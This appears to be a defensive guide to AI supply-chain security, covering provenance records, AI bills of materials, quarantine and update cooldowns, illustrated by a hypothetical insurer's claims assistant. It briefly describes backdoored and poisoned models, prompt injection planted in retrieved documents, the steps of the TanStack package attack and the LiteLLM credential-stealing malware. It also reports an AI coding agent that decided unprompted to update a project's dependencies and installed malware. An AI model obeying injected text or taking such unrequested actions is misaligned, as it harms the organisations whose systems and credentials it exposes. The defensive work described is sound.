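# Provenance, separate approval and quarantine for the models, data, prompts and tools in an AI system

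## What enters an AI system, and what its origin can tell you

An organisation that deploys an AI system usually builds very little of it. It downloads a model that a laboratory trained, adds documents for the model to consult, copies instructions from a template and connects tools that outside developers wrote. Security engineers call the makers and middlemen who supply these parts the system's supply chain. Controlling that chain means finding out where each part came from, keeping new parts out of working systems until someone has examined them, and having a named person other than the requester decide whether to admit them. If nobody can establish where a part came from, the organisation does not use it.

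The components of an AI system are its model weights, data, prompts (including instruction files) and tools. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what a model outputs. Data includes both what the model learned from and what it looks up while answering. Prompts are instructions in ordinary language, and tools are programs that the model can call. A component's provenance is the record, supported by evidence, of who made it, what it was made from, how it was made and who has handled it. A maker's name on a download page is only a claim, so it doesn't establish provenance without supporting evidence.

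The components of an AI system rely on a great deal of ordinary software. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, studied 48 open-source projects typical of production AI systems and found that together they pull in 11,508 packages, about 392 million lines of code in all. Programmers have had years to develop checks for this software, and those checks still apply, but they fit weights, data, prompts and tools less well.

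### An insurer's claims assistant

A hypothetical insurer wants an assistant for its claims staff. The assistant reads an incoming claim, finds the policy wording that applies, drafts a reply and emails it.

The insurer uses an open-weight model, which means the laboratory that developed it published the weights for anyone to download. The full-size release needs more hardware than the insurer owns, so its engineers choose a quantised model, a copy that runs on a smaller machine because it stores the weights at lower precision. A stranger, not the laboratory, made this copy and uploaded it to a public model-sharing site under a name that includes the original's.

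The assistant relies on retrieval data for facts. These are documents that the system looks up and adds to the model's input when it answers. Most are the insurer's own policy documents. The rest come from a feed of repair prices and court rulings that the insurer buys from a data vendor. The insurer has never seen a list of the vendor's sources.

The system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any user input, sets out what the assistant may promise a customer and when it must pass a claim to a person. A claims manager wrote most of it, and an engineer pasted the rest from a template on the web.

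Finally, the system has an email tool, written by an outside developer, that can read the claims mailbox and send messages from it. It connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. The only information the model receives about the tool is its tool definition, which consists of a name, a description and a list of parameters.

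The insurer's own programmers wrote the code that joins these four things together, and it isn't long.

### How behaviour changes while the code stays the same

An AI assistant can behave differently from one month to the next even if its programmers don't change a line of code. In a conventional program, the code determines how data is processed. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) describes AI as blurring the boundary between code and data, since weights, training data and user queries all help determine what the system does.

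Weights are the hardest case because they can't be read. An engineer can read a prompt or script and work out roughly what it will do, but a model's behaviour lies in learned parameters, which Cesarano and Monperrus regard as closed to inspection. A quantised copy of a model, for example, keeps the original's name but computes with different numbers. It can lose measurable accuracy on precise numerical reasoning or on inputs close to a decision boundary, both of which matter to an insurer. Renting a model instead of downloading one doesn't remove the problem. In a widely cited test that Cesarano and Monperrus report, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, and customers had no way to select the earlier version.

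People can also poison a model by deliberately altering data or weights to change how it behaves. The worst form of poisoning plants a backdoor, behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input. The model performs normally the rest of the time, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warns in guidance that seven other national agencies have since joined.

Training data affects a model once, by shaping its weights, while retrieval data affects every answer, and its owner can update it without touching the model. A vendor might change how it cleans its records, or a source might change what a field means, without any version number changing. Retrieved text can also carry a prompt injection, which is text in data or tool output that a model mistakes for an instruction. The insurer's feed is meant to supply repair prices, but its documents could also contain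 a sentence addressed to the assistant, because nothing in their format prevents it.

Changing the instructions in a prompt changes the system's behaviour. An unedited prompt can also stop working when the model changes, because prompts contain unstated assumptions about the model they were tuned for, such as the layout of its output. No package manager records that dependency. A tool's developer can change what the program does when the model calls it, or reword the description that guides when the model calls it.

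Ordinary software tends to fail with an error message or a crash, but Cesarano and Monperrus point out that an AI system with a bad component generally keeps running and returns plausible answers. The insurer may therefore see no sign of a problem once a component is in, which is a strong reason to examine it beforehand.

### Four questions that people run together

Someone who calls a model "verified" might mean that it is unchanged, that they know who made it, that they know how it was made, or that it is safe to use. Each claim needs its own evidence, and proving one does very little to prove the others.

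A hash answers the first question. The publisher runs the file through a public function that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, then posts the result. Changing even one byte of the file changes the fingerprint. Anyone who downloads the file can run the same function on their copy and compare the results. A match shows that the copy has the same bytes the publisher fingerprinted, provided the posted fingerprint came from a trustworthy source. An intruder who can replace a file on a web page can often replace the fingerprint beside it too.

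Integrity therefore means that a component's bytes have not changed since a particular moment, and checking it cannot reveal earlier changes. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that hashes and signatures verify a data file against its source but do not cover modifications made before publication. If someone poisons a dataset in March and the vendor computes the hash in April, the poisoned dataset will pass every customer's check.

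A signature addresses the second question. The signer computes the file's hash and uses a private key to produce a signature that anyone can check with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, a holder of the private key vouched for that hash. Attributing the signature to the laboratory also requires evidence that the key belongs to the laboratory and that nobody has stolen it. The signer may not have made the file. The stranger who quantised the insurer's model could validly sign the copy, and the signature would show that the stranger vouched for it.

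An attestation addresses the third question. It is a signed statement about a component, for instance that a particular build system produced a package from particular source code, or that a particular training run produced a set of weights. Its value depends on whether the signer is honest and could see what happened.

An attack in May 2026 showed how far apart a true statement and a safe package can be. NIST's *CVE-2026-45321*, the US vulnerability database's entry on the case, records 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, which are libraries for web developers, appearing on the npm registry within about six minutes. SLSA (2026), the project behind an industry specification for such attestations (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), has set out the steps:

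1. The attacker proposed a change to the project, and a badly configured workflow ran the attacker's code inside the project's own automation.
2. That code planted altered files in a cache that the release process would later reuse.
3. When the release process ran, the planted code took an identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish the packages.

The malicious packages carried valid, accurate attestations that named the correct repository and workflow. InfoQ (2026) reports that the packages harvested cloud credentials and other keys when installed, and that outside researchers and contributors spotted the compromise within roughly 20 minutes. The worm later spread to more than 170 packages, including some under the name of the AI company Mistral.

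SLSA argues that the poisoned cache would have been blocked by a build system that met its stricter requirements, which isolate each build from the others. It also corrects press reports that the affected system had met them. The project has an interest in defending its own specification, but the requirements are public and the argument looks sound. It concedes more generally that an attestation records what ran but cannot show whether the producer meant to run it.

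Attestations about trained models are weaker still. With ordinary software, a sceptic can sometimes rebuild a package from its source and compare hashes. But two runs of the same training procedure end in different weights, because small differences in scheduling and rounding accumulate over millions of steps, so a mismatch proves nothing. The buyer therefore has to trust whoever made the attestation, and Cesarano and Monperrus argue that an attacker who controlled the training cluster could issue valid attestations for a backdoored model. They propose a partial remedy, which is to verify by hash the steps that do repeat exactly, among which they count quantisation, and to use attestation only for the training run itself.

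No hash, signature or attestation answers the fourth question. SLSA states that it doesn't assess code quality or cover organisations that produce malicious software on purpose, and that consumers need some other basis for trusting a producer. An authentic model from a well-meaning laboratory can also be harmful if the laboratory trained it on data someone else had poisoned. Safety also depends on the job, since a model that drafts a decent covering letter may be a poor choice for working out what a policyholder is owed. Answering the fourth question therefore takes testing, reading and someone's judgement about the particular use.

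Provenance helps expose impostors, even though a component's origin doesn't settle whether it is harmful. An attacker who registers a package under a trusted project's name cannot normally produce an attestation from that project's repository, and SLSA counts this as a real protection even at its less demanding level. Provenance also helps trace which models are affected when a problem is found later. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion samples used to train Stable Diffusion and many other image generators. Cesarano and Monperrus note that nobody could list all the models derived from the dataset.

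### Who asks for these checks

Two official texts ask organisations to check where AI components come from, and neither binds a private company.

The broader one is guidance on AI and machine learning supply chains, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre first published alone on 16 October 2025. On 5 March 2026 it issued a revision with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States (the National Security Agency). According to the summary of changes in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the main additions were advice on quarantining and testing outside data and on testing model performance.

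The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations* is for anyone who develops or deploys AI, including organisations that outsource the entire system. It says buyers should use it when they question vendors. It recommends bills of materials, trusted sources, and a registry of the specific model versions that the organisation has verified, tested and approved. It lets each organisation choose its measures based on its own risk assessment, and refers technical staff to other sources for implementation details.

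The text's evidence on how common these attacks are warrants some care. The October version cited research in which around 25% of organisations had been victims of data poisoning. The March version changed this to "several organisations", and the summary of changes doesn't mention the edit.

The older text is SP 800-218A (Booth and colleagues), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in July 2024. It adds AI-specific advice to NIST's general framework for secure software development. NIST produced it under a 2023 executive order. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but NIST's catalogue page for the publication showed no withdrawal notice in May 2026. Organisations outside government may follow it voluntarily, and it is intended as a starting point for planning, not a checklist.

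Its key recommendation here, part of a task it ranks as high priority, is to verify the "integrity, provenance, and security" of any acquired AI component before using it. Those three words cover all four questions, since "provenance" covers both who and how. Because the provenance of training data is not always known, the recommendation for such data is only that organisations track provenance where they can and document which data lack it.

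NIST would class the insurer as an "AI system producer" because it builds software around somebody else's model. NIST's publication covers choosing and integrating that model, but not running the finished assistant. Its list of acquired components includes datasets, reward models, adaptation layers and configuration parameters, but does not mention prompts or tools. The eight-agency guidance has sections on data, models, software, hardware and third-party services, and none on prompts. Both texts therefore contain very little advice on the pasted half of that system prompt.

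## Listing every component and recording where it came from

Inventories miss components like the pasted half of the insurer's system prompt. Purchase orders and installation logs will show the model and the data feed, but nobody bought or installed the pasted text, and the engineer who copied it may not remember where it came from. Finding components like this requires searching what is already running.

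The finished inventory is usually a bill of materials, a term software engineers borrowed from manufacturing for the list of parts in a product. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the packages in a program, with their makers and versions, in a format other programs can read. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the list to models, data and the other components of an AI system.

### Finding what is already in use

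Security teams call systems that staff have deployed without registering them "shadow AI". Messenger (2026), in *Securing the AI supply chain on GKE*, describes k8s-aibom, a free Google tool for finding them. It monitors a cluster of machines that run Kubernetes, a common system for managing programs across many computers. The tool compares the packaged programs' names, settings and start-up commands with known patterns to identify model servers, agent frameworks and the databases that hold retrieval data, and it writes an AIBOM of what it finds. An unchanged cluster always produces a byte-identical list, so any difference between two lists reflects a change in the cluster. Messenger works for Google and gives no figures for how much the tool misses.

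*AIROM* (2026), an open-source scanner, searches source code for models, prompts and datasets and reports the file and line of each one. *ai evidence bom* finds prompts, tools and MCP servers in traces, the step-by-step logs that some applications emit as they run. According to its documentation, it is experimental and can't give a complete view of systems that emit no traces.

Someone still has to reconcile the results. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which SBOM generators often produced different lists from the same input. At the insurer, the model would probably turn up in a cluster scan, the prompt in a code scan, and the email tool in a trace. The data feed might look like any other folder of documents, and reading the contracts is the quickest way to learn that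 an outside vendor supplies it.

Each entry needs an owner, a named employee who knows why the component is there and receives the maker's notices about it. The claims manager is the natural owner of the system prompt, including the part the engineer pasted in. A component without an owner can stay in service long after anyone needs it, because nobody feels entitled to remove it.

An entry should also describe one exact version. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner bodies issued in July 2026, calls for a new SBOM with every release or update. It also calls for a revised SBOM whenever the author corrects an error or learns something new about a part. For model weights, the file's hash identifies the version. The email tool needs two hashes, one for the program and one for its tool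 definition, because the developer can change either without the other.

The data feed is harder to record because it changes constantly. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo from a US think tank, suggests a time-stamped identifier for such data and warns that very large or scattered collections are hard to hash. The insurer's feed is small enough to save each delivery as a file and hash it.

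### What the G7 list covers

The most official list of what an AIBOM should contain is *Software Bill of Materials for AI*, which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published in May 2026 in collaboration with the European Commission. The group consists of the seven countries' cybersecurity agencies. The list is voluntary and has 50 elements in seven clusters. It supplements the ordinary SBOM, which an AI system still needs for its conventional software.

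| Cluster | Elements | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who wrote the bill, when and with which software, and the author's signature |
| System | 9 | The system's producer, version, components, data flows and area of use |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, how its weights came about, and its limits |
| Datasets | 10 | Each dataset's identity, content, origin and sensitivity |
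| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software and hardware |
| Security | 4 | Controls, certifications, security policy and known vulnerabilities |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and operating figures such as uptime |

The model elements are name, identifier, version, timestamp, producer, description, hash value, hash algorithm, properties, input-output properties, training properties, licence and external references. The description includes the model's lineage, meaning the earlier models it derives from. The producer element can hold several names, such as the company that trained the model and the one that fine-tuned it.

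There is no separate element for the party that supplied the model. Friedman and Leiserson's own proposed list has one, called "model supplier", alongside "model origin" for the organisation that created or published the model. The insurer needs both because it got its weights from a stranger's page, where the laboratory's name appears only as part of a title.

For datasets, the elements are name, description, content, identifier, hash, provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity, dependency relationship and licence. Provenance is the most detailed, covering the sources, the collection method, the cleaning and labelling steps, the creator and, for synthetic data, the generation method. The cluster has no element for a version or date, which is a serious gap for a feed that changes daily. Its examples cover training and evaluation data but don't mention retrieval data. Friedman and Leiserson's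 list includes a version or date and explicitly covers retrieval data.

The G7 text tells the author to write "unknown" for missing values in only four elements: the version of the software that generated the bill, the system version, the model version and the model hash. It gives no such instruction for any dataset element, although the origin of data is often the hardest thing to establish. Under CISA's general rule, the author should state whether missing information in any field is unknown or being withheld by the author. If nobody can tell who produced a component, the author should mark its provenance as unknown. Since the G7 elements supplement an ordinary SBOM, a deployer can reasonably apply CISA's rule to every field.

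### Fields to add for prompts and tools

The G7 list has no cluster or element for prompts. The word appears only in "prompt injection controls", an example of a security measure. Tools appear in three places: "tools used by the AI system" as an example under infrastructure software, "other software tools" as an example under system components, and the interfaces of external services under data flow. A deployer could therefore name the email tool in a complete G7 record without recording its tool definition or its power to send mail.

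The deployer has to add the missing fields. For a prompt or instruction file, these are:

- the full text and its hash
- the author of each passage, with the web address and date of anything pasted
- the place from which the system loads the text, and the people who can edit it
- the model version for which the author wrote it

For a tool, they are:

- the developer, the exact release and the hash of the program
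- whether the program runs on the deployer's machines or on the developer's server, where the developer can change it without sending anything new
- a copy of the tool definition and its hash
- the data that the tool can read and the actions that it can take

These additions fit within existing practice. CISA lets an SBOM include security-relevant files that aren't code, such as configuration files, which a system prompt resembles. The contract wording that Friedman and Leiserson propose for public buyers goes further, requiring suppliers to list retrieval resources, tools and services.

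Friedman and Leiserson also object to the G7 list as a whole. They argue that a list described as voluntary can't serve as a minimum, that elements such as "security controls" are too open-ended for two organisations to fill in alike, and that the drafters didn't build on input from the wider community of makers and users. Friedman is an interested party, because he led efforts to promote SBOMs while he worked for the US government and wants a similar open process for AIBOMs. The point about open-ended fields is still fair, because software can't reliably compare two free-text descriptions of security controls. The identity and hash fields don't have this problem, and a deployer with little time should fill them in first.

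### Choosing between CycloneDX and SPDX

The two dominant file formats are CycloneDX, from OWASP (a non-profit foundation for software security), and SPDX (System Package Data Exchange), from the Linux Foundation. CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used format that software can process, and it names these two.

In *TAIBOM*, Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) compared how the SPDX and CycloneDX formats handle AI components. They found that SPDX treats a dataset as a generic file or package with a name, a licence and a checksum, and cannot record whether it was used for training or testing. CycloneDX has a component type for data and a more detailed scheme for recording vulnerabilities, but it lists datasets without their relationships to each other and doesn't record which training code produced which weights. The researchers concluded that neither format cryptographically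 ties a model to the data and code used to produce it.

Some of this comparison is probably out of date. Safronov and colleagues consulted the formats' web pages in March 2025 and were comparing the formats with their own framework. By June 2026, Friedman and Leiserson credited both formats with support for datasets, provenance and lineage. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026), a review that closed in September, also lists AI and dataset profiles in SPDX 3.

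A deployer with no existing inventory may choose a format based on the available tools. OWASP's generator for models on Hugging Face writes CycloneDX, as do k8s-aibom and *ai evidence bom*. An organisation that already keeps its ordinary software inventory in SPDX has a good reason to stay with it. In either format, an entry's reliability depends on the evidence behind it.

### Grading the evidence behind an entry

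k8s-aibom attaches one of three labels to what it finds. An entry is declared if someone named the component explicitly in the configuration, for instance with a start-up command that specifies a model. It is inferred if the tool worked it out from signs such as the name of a packaged program. It is unresolved if some AI component is clearly running but the tool can't establish which model, weights or version, and such entries go to the security team for review.

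Messenger claims that these labels establish "an unassailable chain of trust" for auditors. That is too strong, because the labels describe how the tool knows what is running, not who made it. If the insurer's engineers start the server with the name of the stranger's quantised copy, the tool will correctly report a declared model whose maker is unknown.

The same labels are more useful when the deployer applies them to each field separately, for origin as well as identity, so that one record can contain all three labels. A field is declared if the maker or supplier has stated its value, inferred if the deployer has deduced it, and unresolved if the value is missing, contradictory or impossible to check.

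Declared values vary a great deal in quality, so it helps to grade the evidence for them:

1. **The maker's bare word.** A contract, a release note or a model card (the description that a maker publishes with a model) states the origin. Safronov and colleagues point out that model cards are self-reported and involve no check on the data, code or weights that they describe.
2. **A statement tied to exact bytes.** The maker also publishes a hash, on a different site from the download.
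3. **A signature from a known key.** The deployer has evidence that the key belongs to the maker.
4. **A signed attestation.** It comes from the system that built or trained the component.
5. **An attestation that others can check.** The signer has entered it in a public log that nobody can quietly rewrite, or outsiders can repeat the step and obtain the same hash.

Safronov and colleagues propose TAIBOM, a framework meant to reach the upper grades. It signs the hashes of the training data, training code, settings and weights separately and links them, so a user can trace a set of weights back to the data that went into it. They state that "trusted" in this scheme doesn't mean "secure", because the scheme depends on honest data providers and signers. They also don't resolve how to withdraw trust from a whole chain when someone discovers a poisoned dataset at its start, or how to make signing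 datasets of several petabytes practical.

A high grade supports only a claim about origin. Even the malicious TanStack packages would have reached at least grade four. To keep claims within the evidence, Koch proposes giving each type of evidence a fixed list of properties it can establish and having a checking system reject any claim outside that list. A bill of materials, for example, can show which components a system contains, but not that anyone has authorised their use. In Koch's scheme, one failed check also blocks a claim however many others passed, so a valid signature couldn't outweigh a mismatched hash. The scheme comes from a single-author preprint and has had no field trials, but both rules are simple enough for a deployer to adopt by hand.

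### The insurer's four records

The table shows the main fields for the components that came wholly or partly from outside. The insurer's own policy documents have a separate record that lists the insurer as the maker.

| Field | Model weights | Vendor's data feed | System prompt | Email tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version | Hash of the weights file | Hash and date of one delivery | Hash of the text after its latest edit | Hashes of the program and of the tool definition |
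| Maker | **Unresolved:** a user account; real identity unknown | The vendor (declared) | Claims manager (declared); **unresolved** for the pasted part, author unknown | Outside developer (declared) |
| Made from | The laboratory's release, to judge by the title (inferred) | **Unresolved:** the vendor withholds its sources | Manager's draft and a web template (declared) | Developer's source code (declared) |
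| Obtained from | Public model-sharing site | Vendor's server | Insurer's own code store | Developer's download page |
| Evidence of origin | A title only, below grade 1 | Contract, grade 1 | Edit history for the manager's part; none for the rest | Release note, grade 1 |
| Access | None of its own | None of its own | None of its own | Reads the claims mailbox and sends mail |
| Owner | Platform engineer | Claims data manager | Claims manager | Head of claims IT |

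The model's record contains a hash that the insurer computed after downloading the file. The hash will reveal later tampering, but it can't connect the file to the laboratory. The only link between the two is a title typed by someone the insurer doesn't know.

CISA's distinction between unknown and withheld information also helps the insurer decide how to respond. The vendor knows its sources but has withheld them, so the insurer can press for them when the contract comes up for renewal. The template's author may be impossible to find, so it may be easier for the claims manager to rewrite that part of the prompt. A component with an unknown or withheld field should stay out of the working system until someone resolves that field.

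### How complete such records are in practice

Most blanks in an AIBOM start as gaps in the documentation written by the model's maker. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, collected the records of 2.9 million public models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They ran OWASP's generator on each one and scored the resulting AIBOM for completeness, without filling any gaps in the maker's documentation. Every AIBOM contained the required structural fields, but the fields that describe the model itself, such as its description, limitations and safety risks, were often empty or thin.

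The full marks for structure mean little, because those fields cover only the minimum the format needs to identify a model. A deployer could receive a bill that passes a format check and still learn almost nothing about where the model came from. Erfan and colleagues generated all the bills themselves, so their figures measure what makers write down, but not how many makers or users issue AIBOMs.

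There is little evidence about how widely AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) are used. Friedman and Leiserson described practical use as "nascent" in June 2026. Several companies sell AIBOM services, and Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one large contractor that claims to keep such records internally, but they give no count.

Suppliers have several reasons for leaving fields blank. Many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, so information about origin is often missing for the models that most people use. Other suppliers don't have the information. A company that buys a cleaned dataset may never learn what the previous holder removed, and a dataset from many countries has no single country of origin. Suppliers also have no agreed minimum for disclosure, so one that wanted to disclose might have to answer each customer's questionnaire separately.

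A buyer can get some assurance through the contract. Friedman and Leiserson suggest requiring the supplier to keep an inventory good enough to show quickly whether a newly discovered problem affects the product, even if the customer never sees it. They also suggest asking for a certificate or outside assessment of a specific point, such as whether the training data came from a jurisdiction with data-protection law. In both cases, the buyer relies on the supplier's word, backed by the threat of a claim for breach of contract.

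Legislation, mainly in the European Union, requires some of this documentation. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. Annex IV of the AI Act covers AI components in more detail, requiring documentation of training methods, training datasets and data provenance, although it doesn't prescribe an AIBOM. The annex is part of the rules for high-risk systems, which an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported that month. A claims assistant probably falls outside these rules, since the high-risk list includes insurance only for risk assessment and pricing in life and health cover.

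Article 53 of the AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers have had to do this for new models since 2 August 2025, and they have until 2 August 2027 for models that were already on the market by then. If the laboratory has published its summary, the insurer can copy the main sources from it into the record for the original model. The summary won't contain a hash of the training data, and it can't show that the stranger's copy came from that model.

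## Holding new material in quarantine

Some blanks in the insurer's records may take weeks to fill, and the files have to stay somewhere in the meantime. Several of the remaining checks also involve loading a model or running a tool, which can set off malicious code. New material therefore waits in quarantine, an isolated area where staff test it before any working system may use it.

The US National Security Agency and six partner agencies gave this advice for models in *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), published on 15 April 2024 (CISA, *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely*, 2024). They tell deployers not to "run models right away in the enterprise environment" and to inspect them first in a secure development zone, especially if the models were pre-trained elsewhere. The advice is for organisations that run AI made by others on their own premises or in a private cloud,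 as the insurer does, and not for those that only use a system somebody else hosts.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give similar advice for data in their later eight-agency guidance. Organisations should store outside data on dedicated isolated systems, scan it automatically for malicious content and poisoning, and move it to internal systems only after verifying "a base level of security". The agencies don't define that level, so each organisation has to set its own. The same treatment suits prompts and tools.

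### Building the area

The 2024 guidance names many of the parts of a quarantine environment, including hardened containers or virtual machines, network monitoring, and firewalls that permit only listed connections, but neither text gives a full design. The insurer could combine the parts as follows.

The quarantine area has its own storage and computers. Staff open each new component on a fresh virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can delete afterwards along with anything the component changed. If they reused a machine, one component could leave behind malicious files that affect the next, like the poisoned cache in the TanStack attack.

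New material can enter the quarantine area only through the fetcher, a small program that can reach the internet. The fetcher downloads one exact version, computes the hash, records the address and time, and stores the file without opening it. The test machines can open files but have no route to the internet, so no machine in the quarantine area can both run a stranger's code and send data to that stranger.

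None of these machines holds production credentials, such as the password to the claims database or a key to the insurer's cloud account. The email tool needs a mailbox, so the insurer gives it a dummy mail server filled with invented claims. If a tool won't work without an outside service, staff can open a connection to that service's address only and record all the traffic.

Files can leave quarantine only through a release program. The program takes the file the fetcher stored, recomputes its hash, and compares it with the hash in the test record. If they match, it copies the file to an internal registry, the only place from which production systems may install anything. The test machines can't write to that registry or alter the stored original. These safeguards prevent a file that changed during testing from being released because its earlier version passed. A model that staff convert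 to another format counts as a new file and needs its own test.

The 2024 guidance also recommends that deployers keep encrypted copies of each release in a tamper-proof archive, with the hashes or keys in a separate vault. An intruder then can't replace both a file and its recorded hash. The insurer can also restore an earlier release from the archive if a new version causes problems.

Most of this is cheap, except the computer that runs the model. The insurer is short of hardware, but testing new models on the production machine overnight would defeat the separation. It would be better to rent a suitable machine for a few days, in a cloud account with no link to the production one.

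### The order of work inside

Staff start with the checks that don't require opening the file, because those carry the least risk.

1. Identify the component. The tester matches the file's hash and download address to its entry in the inventory, and lists anything else that the component will try to install or fetch.
2. Scan it while it is closed. Scanners look for known malware, known vulnerabilities and file types that can carry code. They miss new tricks, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre cites 2025 research in which malicious model files kept appearing on popular sharing sites without being flagged.
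3. Open it on a disposable machine, with settings that load data but refuse to run code where the format allows it. The tester watches for new files, new processes and attempts to reach the network.
4. Run it against test cases. The insurer could use several hundred closed claims with known outcomes, plus some documents with planted instructions to see whether the assistant obeys them.
5. Record the results, the hash, the versions of the scanners and the name of the tester.
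6. Release or reject it. After a rejection, the fetcher keeps the hash on a blocked list so that a colleague can't bring the same file in next month.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre points out that a comparison is worthless if someone has tampered with the reference data, so the insurer keeps the master copy of its test cases, which are closed claims, outside the quarantine area. The insurer also repeats the whole sequence for each update, since a new release of a familiar model can easily be worse at the insurer's job. The 2024 guidance calls for a full evaluation of accuracy, performance and security before an organisation redeploys a changed model.

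### Conditions for leaving

The insurer should write its exit criteria before anyone sees the test results, or a team with a deadline may decide that a near miss is good enough. A reasonable set would be:

- The inventory entry describes this exact hash, and no field about its origin remains unresolved.
- Every scan ran to the end, and someone has explained each warning. A scan that crashed counts as a failure.
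- The test results fall within the limits the insurer set in advance.
- Everything the component depends on has a fixed version and has passed through quarantine too.
- The waiting period has ended, or the record gives the reason for an exception.
- A named person who did not request the component has approved its release for a stated purpose.

Each component in the insurer's example belongs to someone in claims or engineering who wants to use it, so the head of information security is a better choice to authorise releases. The release program should copy a component only if that person's approval is recorded, even when an administrator runs the program by hand. The approver may shorten the wait for an urgent security fix, but the scans and tests still have to run. A component that hasn't met the criteria by a set date is rejected and removed, because otherwise the quarantine area fills with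 files that somebody still hopes to use.

### The LiteLLM compromise

The waiting period, or cooldown, is a fixed time after a component is published during which no one may install it. The idea comes from software packages, where attackers often take over a genuine project and publish a malicious update that automated systems install within minutes.

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets an application send requests to many companies' models. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code collected passwords, cloud credentials and access keys, and sent them to a web address that resembled the project's own. A program had to import version 1.82.7 to trigger the code. Willison (2026) explained the same day, in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*,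 that installing version 1.82.8 was enough.

Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's maintainers say about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and a timeline in Integrity360's *when security scanners become the weapon* implies nearly three hours from the first upload. PyPI runs the registry and breaks its figure down into stages, so its figure deserves the most weight. It counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions between upload and quarantine.

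PyPI also estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations took the newest version available. Users of the project's official container image were not affected because its makers had fixed the version of every dependency. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* describes a case in which an AI coding agent decided to update an experimental project's dependencies and brought in the malware. The company's monitoring did not cover the project, and staff noticed only because of an unusual load on the system.

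If the insurer had opened version 1.82.8 on a quarantined test machine, the malware would have found no keys worth stealing. Its attempt to send data out would have failed and been recorded in the network log. Unlike a cooldown, quarantine works even if nobody else has noticed the attack.

The scanners that check quarantined material can themselves be compromised. LiteLLM's maintainers believe the compromise began with Trivy, a security scanner that ran in their release process. Scanners are also outside software and often run with broad permissions, so the insurer should pin each scanner to a specific version and give it no credentials.

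### How long to wait

A cooldown stops an attack only if someone discovers the malicious release and the registry removes it before the wait ends. The table shows how long that took in nine well-known cases. The figures for LiteLLM and telnyx, a telephony library, come from PyPI. Those for Axios and Nx come from Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026), and those for the other JavaScript packages from GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*. xz-utils, a compression library for Linux, is the exception to the pattern. Its first altered release appeared on 24 February 2024, and the engineer who found the backdoor disclosed it 34 days later, on 29 March.

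| Package | Time until discovery or removal |
|---|---|
| chalk, debug and about a dozen others (one attack) | About 2 hours |
| LiteLLM | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Axios | About 3 hours |
| telnyx | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| Nx (the "s1ngularity" attack) | About 4 hours |
| Solana web3.js, ua-parser-js, Ledger Connect Kit (three attacks) | Hours in each case |
| xz-utils | About five weeks |

William Woodruff, a programmer who made an influential case for cooldowns in November 2025, examined ten attacks. *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that eight of them had a window of less than a week. A seven-day wait would therefore have outlasted the window in eight cases, a shorter wait in at most eight, and a longer wait in at least eight.

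| Wait | Stopped, of the nine cases above | Stopped, of Woodruff's ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 8 (89%) | At most 8 |
| 3 days | 8 (89%) | At most 8 |
| 7 days | 8 (89%) | 8 (80%) |
| 14 days | 8 (89%) | Between 8 and 10 |

These percentages probably overstate how well cooldowns work. Both samples consist of attacks that became famous, the samples may overlap, and neither can include undiscovered malicious releases. GitHub reviewed a larger set of 21 attacks from 2018 to 2026 and says only that a cooldown could have filtered out the majority of the short-lived ones.

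In the nine cases, most of the protection comes from the first day of waiting. A longer wait mainly adds a margin for releases that appear on a Friday night or contain malware that takes longer to spot. PyPI suggests three days, which has also been the default since July 2026 in Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). Datadog calls one week the commonly recommended figure, and the security company Snyk delays its automatic upgrades by 21 days.

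Seven days was also the usual choice among early users. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had turned the feature on by the end of April 2026, and that 64.3% of the general delays they set were seven days. This is weak evidence that seven is the right number, because many of these projects may have chosen it only to clear a warning. Automated security checkers prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions made purely for security, and Nesbitt notes that one such checker, zizmor, flags anything shorter than seven days by default.

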